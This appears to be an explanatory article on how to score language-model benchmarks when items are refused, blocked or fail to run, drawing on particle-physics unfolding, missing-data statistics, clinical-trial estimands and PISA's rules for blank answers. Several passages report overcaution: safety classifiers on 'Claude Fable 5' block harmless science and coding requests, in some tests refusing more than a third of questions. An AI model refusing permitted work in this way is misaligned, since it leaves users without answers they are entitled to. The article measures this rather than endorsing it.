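# Correcting benchmark scores for refusals and failed runs with particle physics methods for missed and fake events

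## Unscored benchmark items and lost particle events

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the model's responses. The published score is usually the share of items the model got right. Some items never get a mark, such as when the model refuses, a program crashes, or the output is unreadable, and how the evaluator handles these items can change the score a great deal. Particle physicists have a similar problem, since no detector registers everything that happens inside it, and they have long-established methods for estimating the full count from the partial one. Evaluators can use the arithmetic of those methods almost unchanged. Whether the result is sensible depends on why the items went unmarked, and physicists usually know much more about their missed events than evaluators know about their unmarked items.

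### How a run becomes a score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists four decisions as part of an evaluation's protocol: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs. Once these are settled, the evaluation software sends each item to the model, collects the output and passes it to a scorer, which may be a text match against a reference answer, a suite of software tests or a second language model. In the simplest case, a right answer counts 1, a wrong one counts 0, and the score is the average.

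A benchmark's accuracy depends on which items are counted in the denominator. *Scoring Policy*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, gives the example of a run with four items. The model gets one item right and one wrong. On the third, the scoring code fails with an error, and on the fourth, the grader model returns text from which the software cannot extract a verdict. Inspect leaves the last two items out of the denominator and reports an accuracy of 0.5. If the error on the third item had occurred earlier, while the model was still working, the evaluator could have set Inspect to score the unfinished work. Marking that work "incorrect" would have lowered the accuracy to 1/3.

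### How items drop out

A model may decline to answer a benchmark item, or a separate safety filter may block it, and the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller automated AI systems that detect certain requests and outputs. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a classifier block and a refusal by the model both return the stop reason "refusal". Another field names the category of block, but it can be empty, so an evaluator who logs only the stop reason cannot tell afterwards which happened. A block can also interrupt an answer partway through, leaving a fragment. If the caller has arranged for a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, to take over blocked requests, the log contains a fallback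 answer instead of a gap.

Failed runs are attempts that end without a gradable output because of a crash, a timeout, some other limit or an unreadable format. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect by default stops the whole evaluation at the first error. An evaluator can instead set a tolerance, say 10% of items, and the run then finishes with a warning and leaves the failed items unscored. Failed requests can also be retried. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, retries a failed request up to 30 times and then reviews the remaining failures by hand, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. However, if a bug affects only certain kinds of input, retrying gives those inputs extra attempts, so UK AISI advises evaluators to check whether retried items score differently from the rest.

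Inspect treats unparseable output differently depending on whether it comes from the tested model or the grader. If the tested model's output does not follow the requested format, Inspect's extraction scorers mark the item incorrect and keep it in the denominator. If the grader's verdict is garbled, Inspect drops the item from the denominator. A refusal that the scorer detects is labeled "no answer", which is worth zero by default, and stays in the denominator. A single run can therefore exclude some items and give others an automatic zero, although no answer was judged in either case.

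Here, a dropped item is one that the evaluator attempted or sent to the model but that has no score, for whatever reason. Automatically scoring a refusal or a crash as zero hides a dropped item, and an evaluator has to find it in the log before correcting for the loss. Repeated attempts can also hide one. If the model answers an item correctly on one attempt and the other attempt goes unscored, Inspect's default averaging marks the item as fully correct and leaves it out of the count of unscored items.

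### Two simple scores

Write N for the number of items in the benchmark, m for the number that received a score, and k for the number scored correct. The number of dropped items is N − m. Two scores follow directly:

- answered-only score = k / m
- zero-filled score = k / N

In an invented run with N = 100, m = 80 and k = 60, the model got 60 items right and 20 wrong, and the other 20 dropped out. Its answered-only score is 60/80, or 75%, and its zero-filled score is 60/100, or 60%. The difference between the two always equals the answered-only score times the dropped share, here 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, so it cannot exceed the dropped share. If one item in a hundred drops out, the two scores differ by at most one percentage point.

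Losses can also be larger. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, gives the testing company Vals AI's results for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, accuracy was 93.18%, which ranked second. Counting every refusal as a failure lowered accuracy to 55.56% and the model's rank to 94th. The lower figure is a zero-filled score, but the higher one includes points that Opus 4.8 earned, so it is not an answered-only score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that the refusals especially affected biology and cybersecurity questions. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals on such tasks were still frequent in the next version.

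Both simple scores are correct as descriptions, but they can mislead when used to estimate how the model would have done on all N items. That depends on the would-be outcome of each dropped item, meaning whether the model would have been right had its answer been produced and scored. Using the zero-filled score as the estimate means guessing that the model would have got none of the 20 right. Using the answered-only score means guessing that it would have got 15 of them right, the same three in four as on the rest. Which quantity an evaluator should want is a separate question, since a user who meets a refusal gets no answer whether or not the model would have been right.

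### Missed and fake events

In particle physics, an event is a single collision or other interaction, together with the particles that come out of it. The detector distorts what it measures, for example because particles run into support structures, cables and cooling pipes, or because some detector components no longer work, as *Imagiro* (Wynne, 2012) mentions in describing a software package for correcting such measurements. Physicists therefore distinguish the true distribution of a quantity such as energy from the measured one. *Improved iterative Bayesian unfolding* (D'Agostini, 2010) describes the true distribution as what one would observe with a perfect detector and no background, and the measured distribution as a noisy distortion of it. Unfolding means estimating the true distribution from the measured one. Anyone can then compare the result directly with other experiments and new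 theories without simulating the detector again each time, as *A Practical Guide to Unbinned Unfolding* (Canelli, Cormier and colleagues, 2025) explains.

Simulation makes unfolding possible by giving the physicist both the true and the measured values of events. In the chain Wynne describes, one program generates collisions according to theory, which fixes the true properties of every event. Another follows the particles through a detailed model of the detector, and further programs imitate the electronics. The same reconstruction software used on real data then turns the simulated readout into measured values. Every simulated event that survives the chain has a true value and a measured value. From many such pairs, the physicist tabulates how often a true value in one bin (one interval of the histogram) ends up in each of the measured bins. D'Agostini calls a bin of the true distribution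 a cause and a bin of the measured distribution an effect, and adds one more effect bin, labelled "trash", for events that end up in none of the measured bins.

Using the table in reverse by simple matrix inversion tends to produce impossible results, such as negative probabilities, so D'Agostini proposed a method based on Bayes' theorem instead.

A missed event is a true event with no matching measured event, and a fake event is a measured event with no matching true event. Wynne points out that both are likely when events must pass a selection based on their uncorrected measured values. Suppose a measurement covers events above 100 units of energy. An event with a true energy of 102 that the detector measures as 97 fails the selection and counts as missed. An event with a true energy of 98 and a measured energy of 103 passes and counts as fake. Physicists correct for missed events using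 the efficiency, the probability that an event from a given cause is measured at all. If the simulation shows an efficiency of 80% for some cause, and the physicist has attributed 60 measured events to it, she divides 60 by 0.8 and estimates 75 true events. Fake events need an extra bin.

### Why the likeness tempts, and where it first fails

A dropped benchmark item looks like a missed event, because there was something to measure but no measurement came out. A point that the tested model did not earn, such as one for a fallback answer by Opus 4.8, looks like a fake event. The share of items of a given kind that get a score looks like an efficiency. In the invented run, 80% of all items get a score, the same figure as in the detector example. Physics also offers ready-made methods that have been used for decades, while evaluators have mostly had only a choice of denominators.

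But the physicist does not know how many events took place. D'Agostini describes the purpose of unfolding as finding the true number of events in each cause bin, and outside the simulation there is no list of events to consult. An evaluator has a list of all N = 100 benchmark items and can identify the 20 that dropped out, read them and sort them by subject. The only unknown is how many of those 20 the model would have got right. Because N is known, the evaluator can also check any correction, since the estimated numbers of items the model would get right and wrong, including the scored ones, must add up to 100.

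To fill in the missing whole number, the evaluator has to assume something about why the items dropped out, even when N is known.

### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

Statisticians' standard vocabulary for such assumptions goes back to Donald Rubin. Before 1976, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), the popular practice was to assume that data went missing totally at random. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out the weakest general conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that causes the gaps and still always draw correct inferences. Textbooks now teach the result as three kinds of missing data, though the labels have shifted a little. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that the 1976 paper did not mention "missing completely at random" and that later authors have used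 "missing at random" in two different senses. The plain definitions in van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* are enough for a benchmark.

Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same probability of being missing. Van Buuren's example is a weighing scale with flat batteries. A benchmark example is a run that loses 20 items from a randomly shuffled queue to a short network outage. Those 20 items are a random sample of the benchmark, so the model would have got about 15 of them right, and its 75% score on the answered items is a fair estimate of its score on the full benchmark.

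Data are missing at random if that probability is the same only within groups that the observed data define. The name is unhelpful, because the losses can be very uneven. A scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, which does no harm as long as someone wrote down the surface. In symbols, with X for what the evaluator knows about every item and Y for the would-be outcome:

P(scored | X, Y) = P(scored | X)

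Suppose 40 of the 100 invented items are about biology, and a safety filter blocks 20 of those regardless of whether the model would have answered correctly. The model gets 50 of the 60 other items right and 10 of the 20 remaining biology items, which is still 60 correct out of 80. But at its 50% success rate on biology, it would have got about 10 of the blocked items right, so the full score is near 70%. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw uneven losses of this sort with Claude Fable 5, where requests went to the fallback model in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. That pattern is hard to reconcile with losses completely at random, but it doesn't show whether blocking among the science questions was related to whether the model would have answered correctly.

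Data are missing not at random when items alike in everything the evaluator knows have different chances of getting a score depending on whether the model would have been right. The equation then fails. In Van Buuren's example, this is a scale that fails more often for heavier objects. A time limit can easily have this effect on a benchmark, because a model may run longest on the problems it cannot solve. If the model would have got 2 of the 20 timed-out items right, the full score is 62%. The bias can also run in the other direction. A filter that reads outputs might block a detailed, correct answer to a biology question and let a muddled one pass. If the model would have got 19 of the 20 blocked items right, the full score is 79%.

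All these cases have the same N, m and k, so the three totals are not enough to distinguish them. Losses in a particle detector are often not at random either, since the chance of recording an event can depend on its true energy, which may be the quantity under study. Physicists can correct for this because they get an efficiency for each true bin from the simulation. When no such information is available, van Buuren names two strategies: find more data about the causes of the missingness, or run what-if analyses to see how much the result changes under different assumptions.

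## Deciding what the score should measure

Rubin's three kinds all assume that something is missing, but whether a refused benchmark item is missing depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose a chatbot refuses a chemistry question. A teacher who wants to know how often the chatbot gives her students a right answer should count the item as wrong, because a student who asked that question would have got no answer. A researcher who wants to know how much chemistry the model has learned has no result for that item and would need to estimate it. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the score should measure before deciding whether to correct it for refusals.

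### Three targets

Most of what evaluators want from a benchmark with dropped items comes down to one of three quantities.

Delivered accuracy is how often the system, as its users get it, answers correctly, with refusals counted as wrong. If the model or its safeguards caused every drop, delivered accuracy equals the zero-filled score, k/N, and the evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about how the dropped runs would have turned out. This measure suits someone deciding which model to buy.

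Would-be accuracy is how often the model would be right if it always answered. It equals (k + u)/N, where u is the number of dropped items the model would have got right. The evaluator does not know u but can estimate it with the corrections from particle physics. Would-be accuracy matters to anyone asking what a model can do, for instance because safeguards can fail or the developer can loosen them.

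Accuracy when answering, the answered-only score k/m, is the share of answered items that the model gets right. It may matter most to a user who can pass refused questions to a colleague or another model. The title of LatchBio's evaluation on biological data analysis, *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, refers to this kind of accuracy. But which items count depends on which ones the model refuses. A model that answered only the ten easiest questions could score 100%, and two models with the same score may have answered quite different questions.

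In the invented run, 80 of the 100 items were scored and 60 were right, so delivered accuracy is 60% and accuracy when answering is 75% (60 of 80). Would-be accuracy is (60 + u)%, where u is the number of unscored items the model would have got right, anywhere from 0 to 20.

The three can differ much more. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, Claude Fable 5's fallback rate was 100%, according to a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives scores between 84% and 93% on the same benchmark for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Without a fallback model, Fable 5's delivered accuracy on ProgramBench would be zero. Its would-be accuracy should be close to Mythos 5's score. Its accuracy when answering would be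 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

### Sorting the drops by cause

The evaluator also has to check what caused each drop. If a power cut hits the evaluator's own machines, no user would have lost that answer, so the item's result is unknown even for delivered accuracy. Suppose that of the 20 dropped items in the invented run, the model refused 12 and exceeded the time limit on 4, and a crash on the evaluator's server lost the other 4. The 16 refusals and timeouts count as wrong for delivered accuracy. The evaluator should rerun the 4 items lost in the crash. If that is impossible, leaving them out gives 60/96, or 62.5%, assuming the crash affected items at random.

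The table below sorts the common causes. "Gap" means the item has a definite outcome under that target, but the evaluator has not observed it.

| Cause of the drop | Delivered accuracy | Would-be accuracy | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or safety block | Wrong | Gap | Leave out |
| Endless loop or exhausted limit | Wrong | Gap if the question allows more time, otherwise wrong | Leave out |
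| Answer in an unreadable format | Wrong if a program reads the answers, otherwise regrade | Regrade | Regrade |
| Failure of the evaluator's machines or grader | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Faulty item with no valid answer key | Leave out for every model | Leave out for every model | Leave out for every model |

Published practice is less tidy. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. They first removed 93 questions that the health ministry had withdrawn or for which it had published no single usable answer. Comparisons between models stay fair because the same 93 questions are removed for all of them. The researchers then counted every non-answer as wrong, including refusals, unreadable answers, server errors, timeouts and results missing from the files.

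Xun and colleagues give good reasons for counting refusals as wrong. A fixed denominator keeps the models comparable, and no model can raise its score by abstaining on hard questions. They argue that a licensing exam measures correct answers, not selective abstention. But a model cannot use a server timeout or a lost results file to avoid a hard question. Counting those failures as wrong only lowers the scores of the models that happened to have more of them.

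One of their experiments removed the images from questions that included them. In a small fraction of responses, OpenAI's GPT-5 models left the answer empty and explained that the figure was missing. The policy counts these responses as wrong, just like a confident bad guess, although in a hospital the empty answer would be much better.

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice. They tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic arithmetic, such as sorting numbers or finding a median. They checked their answer-extraction software by hand on 500 responses and found that it failed on 1.3%. Of the failures, 47% contained several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and 22% were broken output, such as one character repeated endlessly. Those percentages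 are hard to reconcile with the sample, since 1.3% of 500 is only six or seven responses.

Srivastava and colleagues call these failures genuine problems of the models, not limits of their software, and take that as support for leaving the responses out of the accuracy calculation. For delivered accuracy, it supports counting them as wrong, because a user would also have met any failure the model caused. Exclusion makes more sense for accuracy when answering, at least for endless repetition. A response with two contradictory answers is harder to classify, because the model did answer. The choice can move the average score here by at most 1.3 percentage points, though a model that is unusually prone to loops could gain more from exclusion.

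Unreadable answers are hard to score because either the model or the evaluator's software may be at fault. The research group Epoch AI gives a model no points on a GPQA Diamond question unless it writes its answer in the required form, the word "Answer" followed by a colon and a letter. Random guessing should yield 25% on this benchmark, yet Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 averaged 15% over 16 runs. A model that guessed every answer would score 15% if two in five of its answers were badly formatted. The rule is reasonable if another program will read the answers, but a score below chance is not very useful as a measure of scientific knowledge.

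Sometimes the software is plainly responsible for a missed answer. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from about 46% to 54% when evaluators extracted answers with a model instead of a fixed text pattern, while GPT-4.1's changed by less than one point. GPT-4o had given those answers all along, but the text pattern had missed them. An evaluator who counted them as wrong would have mistaken a formatting problem for an eight-point difference in scientific ability.

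Either the evaluator or the model may also be responsible when a run hits a time or token limit, since the evaluator sets the limit and the model exhausts it. Srivastava and colleagues report a case where a 1,024-token limit lowered a reasoning model's accuracy from 72% to 44%. In the runs they examined, the model used its tokens restating the problem and listing methods, and ran out before finishing. For delivered accuracy, the sensible limit is the one users have, and a model that exceeds it has failed. For would-be accuracy, the evaluator has to state how much time the model would get, because "if it always answered" does not specify a time limit.

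The clearest cases of failure on the evaluator's side come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix. In its April 2025 announcement of GPT-4.1, OpenAI reported a score of 54.6%, which omits 23 problems whose solutions could not run on its infrastructure. Scoring them as 0, which OpenAI calls conservative, lowers the score to 52.1%.

OpenAI listed the 23 problems by name, so anyone can rescore another model on the remaining 477. Few readers will do so, and other evaluators have left out different numbers of problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its machines, Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI used 477 again for GPT-5. For later releases, Anthropic fixed the faults and used all 500, which is the best way to treat such a gap.

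Evaluators may also make the choice without noticing, since a refusal in Inspect usually scores zero. As UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains, they can instead make Inspect raise an error whenever a model refuses. They can also set it to continue with the remaining items.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 several testing organisations had to decide publicly, within days of each other, what their scores for Claude Fable 5 should measure. Anthropic had tuned the model's safeguards to be cautious. It warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the average at less than 5% of sessions. When a request was blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 took over automatically. In the API, which most evaluators used, a blocked request failed unless the evaluator had switched on the fallback.

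Anthropic offered two systems under one name, and each has its own delivered accuracy. In the version with a fallback, a correct answer from Opus 4.8 counts as correct because the user receives it. In the version without one, the same item is a refusal and counts as wrong. Neither figure needs correcting as a measure of delivered accuracy, but neither should be read as a measure of Fable 5's own ability.

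Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the version with the fallback and published blended scores, which count Opus 4.8's answers like any others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, the blended score was 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. The safeguards intervened on 9% of the questions, so at most 9 of the 53 points could have come from Opus 4.8. On GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work, Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on only 2% of tasks, so the blended score is very nearly a score for Fable 5 itself.

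Vals AI also ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. An overall average can hide a very large effect in one subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the two overall index scores were nearly the same, 75.14% against 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond the model fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and to 94th place.

The two GPQA figures also give a minimum for Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. If both come from the same run, the difference of 37.62 points is all due to right answers by Opus 4.8. The safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37.62% of the questions, leaving at most 62.38% for Fable 5. It got 55.56% of all questions right by itself, so its accuracy when answering was at least 55.56/62.38, or about 89%. The 94th place is a fair ranking for a product that refuses more than a third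 of a science test, but a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

The 93.18% is also an imperfect measure of Fable 5's knowledge, because it includes Opus 4.8's answers to the blocked questions. It equals Fable 5's would-be accuracy only if Fable 5 would have got as many of those questions right as Opus 4.8 did. Fable 5 was the stronger model on most benchmarks, so the blended score may be a little too low, but the two published figures aren't enough to confirm that.

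Long tasks made the sorting harder still. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of extended computer work, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. The only trace was a separate log entry. The evaluators therefore compared models both on the tasks Fable 5 had finished unaided and on all tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the unaided tasks, close to the 23.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Where Opus 4.8 had stepped in, the pass rate was 17.6%, and the composite was 22.0%. A mix of 65% unaided and 35% assisted tasks would average 21.0%, so the newsletter's figures may come from slightly different sets of tasks.

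It is harder to decide what is missing when a block comes partway through a task. LatchBio found with the later Claude Fable 5.1 that, on most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. A filter can then be triggered by the model's own work as well as by the question, so one attempt at an item may be blocked while another is not. A blocked attempt still counts as a failure for delivered accuracy, but for would-be accuracy it raises the suspicion that the losses are not random.

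*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, and that any score with the safeguards on can go out of date because Anthropic can retune them at any time. Anthropic soon re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier, and its score on the software benchmark APEX-SWE was 54.8%, roughly 10 points lower than in June, according to *Fable 5 is back* by Mercor, the company that runs the benchmark. Mercor attributes the loss mainly to the classifier, which sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Delivered accuracy therefore needs a date, because it can change whenever the product does. Would-be accuracy changes only if the underlying model does, but outside evaluators could not observe it because they had no access to Mythos 5.

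Evaluators were still using different conventions for Fable 5.1 in September. Vals AI again reported two sets of scores, one that included fallback answers and one that counted those tasks as failures. Artificial Analysis (2026) again published blended scores, and noted that the fallback models had supplied about 4% of the output tokens. That figure is not comparable with the 8% of tasks it had reported in June, because answers vary in length.

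In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the same plan. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first on its index, with a score of 65, and labels the entry "Max, Default Fallback" (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Readers can tell from the label that the tested system includes fallback models, but not how many of the 65 points came from them.

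An evaluator can report more than one of these scores from a single log. If the fallback is on, Inspect records which model produced each response, according to UK AISI. The evaluator can count the fallback answers as they stand, which gives delivered accuracy with a fallback; count them as failures, which gives delivered accuracy without one; or leave those items out, which gives accuracy when answering. However, when a fallback model answers, Anthropic's interface no longer reports which policy area triggered the block, so an evaluator who wants to sort the drops by subject will lack that information.

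### Rescue drugs in clinical trials

Drug regulators had this argument before AI evaluators did. In a trial of a painkiller, some patients stop taking the drug, and others take a "rescue" drug because the first is not working. Statisticians long tended to treat what happened afterwards as a missing-data problem, often without stating what quantity they wanted to estimate. To change this, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted guideline E9(R1) in 2019. Under this guideline, the people who run a trial should define their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a statistical method.

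The guideline calls events such as stopping the drug or taking a rescue drug "intercurrent events" and keeps them separate from missing data, which are values that would matter for the chosen estimand but nobody collected. A pain score after a patient has taken the rescue drug may be essential for one estimand and irrelevant for another. Similarly, the teacher counts a refusal as a result, while the researcher treats it as missing data.

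ICH E9(R1) describes five strategies for intercurrent events. The rescue drug corresponds closely to a fallback model, and each strategy has some counterpart in benchmark scoring:

- Under a treatment policy strategy, statisticians use the patient's outcome no matter what other drugs the patient took. Artificial Analysis did this with its blended scores.
- Under a composite strategy, taking the rescue drug itself counts as a failure of the treatment. Vals AI's lower set of scores follows this rule.
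- Under a hypothetical strategy, they ask what would have happened without the intercurrent event. Would-be accuracy belongs here.
- Under a while-on-treatment strategy, they use only what they observed before the event. An evaluator who scores the unfinished work from an interrupted task does something similar.
- Under a principal stratum strategy, they look only at the kind of patient who would not have the event, for example those who could tolerate either of two drugs. The counterpart is a comparison of two models on the items that both of them answer.

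The last of these is easier to measure for models than for patients. In most trials, a patient receives only one of the two drugs, so nobody can observe directly who would have tolerated both. An evaluator can send every item to both models and see which ones both answer. Scoring the models on those items removes the main objection to accuracy when answering, which is that each model selects the questions it is scored on, but the result covers only the shared items.

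The guideline also calls for a precise description of any hypothetical scenario, and benchmark reports would benefit from the same precision. "If the model always answered" might mean that the developer switched off the safety filter, that someone reworded the question until it passed the filter, or that the developer trained the model never to refuse. These scenarios could produce different answers to the same question, and therefore different values of u. For a filter outside the model, the natural scenario is the same model with the filter off. Refusals by the model itself have no such obvious scenario, because changing the model's refusal habits makes it, to some extent, a different model.

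### Omitted and unreached questions in PISA

School tests have time limits too. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, distinguishes two kinds of blank answer. If a student skips a question and answers a later one, PISA calls the skipped question "omitted" and scores it as wrong, presumably because the student saw it and had no answer. If a student leaves every question blank from some point to the end of the test, PISA treats the first of those blanks as omitted and the rest as "not reached".

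Before 2015, PISA scored questions that students did not reach as wrong when estimating a student's proficiency, but ignored them when estimating their difficulty. From the 2015 round, it treated them in both calculations as if the student had never received them. It made the change for consistency, and because the old rule had favoured students who guessed at random as time ran out over those who left the same questions blank. Xun and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that a rule could let a model gain by leaving hard questions blank. Both worries are reasonable, and no scoring rule for blanks removes every such incentive.

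A benchmark timeout is usually closer to a question a student omitted than to one the student did not reach. Students have one time limit for a whole section, so slow work at the start leaves less time for the end, but evaluators commonly set a separate limit for each item. A model that times out has received the question and used all the time allowed for it, so the timeout counts as a failure when measuring delivered accuracy. An unreached question corresponds to an item still in the queue when the evaluator's budget ran out or an error stopped the run. The model never received that item, so the evaluator can send it later.

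## The efficiency correction and its benchmark version

An evaluator who wants would-be accuracy must estimate how many of the dropped items the model would have got right. Particle physicists do the same for missed events by dividing the observed count by an efficiency. D'Agostini (1995), in *A multidimensional unfolding method based on Bayes' theorem*, made that division part of a longer procedure that also corrects for blurred measurements. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), from the ATLAS experiment at CERN, still describes this procedure as the standard one for binned data. For a benchmark with a reliable grader, the procedure reduces to one short formula. The formula needs two efficiencies, which the evaluator cannot estimate from the benchmark's counts alone.

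### Sharing out the measured events

When D'Agostini wrote, most physicists corrected each bin separately. They simulated the detector, took the ratio of measured to true events in each bin, and divided their real counts by that ratio. This works only if few events end up in the wrong bin. D'Agostini's method accounts for events that move between bins.

It needs two inputs. One is a prior, P(Ci), the share of true events the physicist expects from each cause before looking at the data. If she has no idea, she can give every cause the same share. The other is P(Ej | Ci), the probability that an event from cause Ci produces effect Ej, which she estimates by simulation.

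Suppose that 800 low-energy and 400 high-energy collisions take place in an invented detector. The physicist does not know these numbers, but her simulation gives her this table:

| | Low-energy event (C1) | High-energy event (C2) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured as low (E1) | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Measured as high (E2) | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Not measured | 0.20 | 0.50 |

On average the detector will record 580 events as low (560 correctly and 20 by mistake) and 260 as high (180 correctly and 80 by mistake). It will miss the other 360.

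The physicist first uses Bayes' theorem to work out where a measured event probably came from:

P(Ci | Ej) = P(Ej | Ci) P(Ci) / Σl P(Ej | Cl) P(Cl)

The sum in the denominator runs over all causes. If she starts with a prior of one half for each cause, an event measured as low has a 0.70/0.75 = 93% probability of being a low-energy event. An event measured as high has a 0.10/0.55 = 18% probability of being a low-energy event.

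Using these proportions, she then assigns 93% of the 580 measured events and 18% of the 260 to low energy, about 589 in total, and the remaining 251 to high energy.

Next she corrects for missed events. The efficiency of a cause is the sum of its probabilities over all the measured effects, here 0.80 for low energy and 0.50 for high energy. Sharing and division together give D'Agostini's estimate of the true number of events from each cause:

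n(Ci) = (1/εi) × Σj n(Ej) P(Ci | Ej), where εi = Σj P(Ej | Ci)

This comes to 589/0.80 = 736 low-energy events and 251/0.50 = 503 high-energy events. The estimate is still some way off, because the physicist started from the false assumption that the two kinds were equally common. But it now puts low energy at 59% of the total, which is closer to the truth than 50%. She can use 59% as the new prior and repeat the calculation:

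| Round | Low-energy events | High-energy events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 736 | 503 |
| 2 | 771 | 446 |
| 3 | 786 | 422 |
| 4 | 793 | 410 |
| Truth | 800 | 400 |

D'Agostini stops when an estimate differs little from the previous one, and later said this usually takes two or three rounds. With real data and many bins, running many more rounds makes the result worse, because the estimate begins to follow random fluctuations in the counts. *A Comment on "A multidimensional unfolding method based on Bayes' theorem"* (Betancourt, 2010) explains that each round scales a cause up or down according to how far the measured counts exceed or fall short of the predicted ones. The scaling stops when the predictions match the data, but many jagged distributions can match the same data, and the procedure eventually settles on one of them. To counter this, D'Agostini smooths the estimate before using it as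 the next prior.

Using the same data several times is odd for a Bayesian method. D'Agostini concedes the objection in principle in his lecture notes, *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* (1995), and calls the repetition a "trick" for giving the data more weight than the prior. *Data Unfolding Methods in High Energy Physics* (2016) describes the method's similarity to Bayes' law as accidental. On this view, D'Agostini had reinvented the expectation-maximization algorithm, a general way of finding the values that make incomplete data most probable. *Machine Learning-based Unfolding for Cross Section Measurements* (2025) gives the same account and adds that physicists stop the algorithm early.

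### The probabilities that the data never correct

Each round improves the prior, but D'Agostini points out that the probabilities P(E | C) in the simulated table "are not updated by the observations". A physicist who is unsure of these probabilities has to repeat the unfolding with each plausible version and see how much the result changes.

The counts may not reveal an error in the table. Suppose the real detector is twice as sensitive to high-energy events as the simulated one. It measures 10% of them as low, 90% as high, and misses none. Then 200 high-energy events will add 20 to the low count and 180 to the high count, the same as 400 events did before. The physicist sees the same 580 and 260, uses her faulty table, and arrives at 400 high-energy events, twice the true number. Collecting more data from this detector would make her more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

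Physicists can accept this because the table describes the detector, which they can study separately. D'Agostini notes that each column concerns only one cause, so physicists can simulate the causes in whatever numbers are convenient, without matching the real mixture of low and high energies.

In the 1995 version, losses appear only indirectly, in that the probabilities in a column add up to less than 1. In 2010, D'Agostini added the trash bin for these losses, which corresponds to the "not measured" row in the table above. The probabilities for each cause now add up to 1, and the efficiency is 1 minus the probability of the trash bin.

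The extra bin helps account for the uncertainty in probabilities estimated from a limited number of simulated events. D'Agostini describes this uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which requires a complete set of outcomes, so the losses have to be one of them. His newer program draws many possible tables of probabilities from this distribution and unfolds the data with each one, so the spread of the results includes the uncertainty from the limited simulation. The spread does not include the chance that the simulation is wrong about the detector, unless the physicist also draws from tables based on different simulations.

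When the physicist shares out real events, the sum runs only over the measured bins, because nobody can count the events in the trash.

### Two causes and three effects

For a benchmark, the causes are the two would-be outcomes, correct and incorrect. The effects are "scored correct", "scored incorrect" and "dropped", and the last of these is the trash bin. If the grader never makes a mistake, the table looks like this:

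| | Would-be correct | Would-be incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Scored correct | ε1 | 0 |
| Scored incorrect | 0 | ε2 |
| Dropped | 1 − ε1 | 1 − ε2 |

Here ε1 is the probability that an item gets a score if the model would have answered it correctly, and ε2 is the probability that it gets a score if the model would have answered it incorrectly.

The two zeros make D'Agostini's first step trivial. An item scored correct can have come only from the would-be correct items, so Bayes' theorem gives that cause a probability of 1 under any prior that does not rule it out. All k items scored correct go to one cause, and all m − k items scored incorrect go to the other. Dividing by the efficiencies gives k/ε1 would-be correct items and (m − k)/ε2 would-be incorrect ones, so the estimated would-be accuracy is

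(k/ε1) / (k/ε1 + (m − k)/ε2)

A second round would divide the items in exactly the same way. The prior and the iterations have dropped out, leaving only the part of the method that D'Agostini says the data never update.

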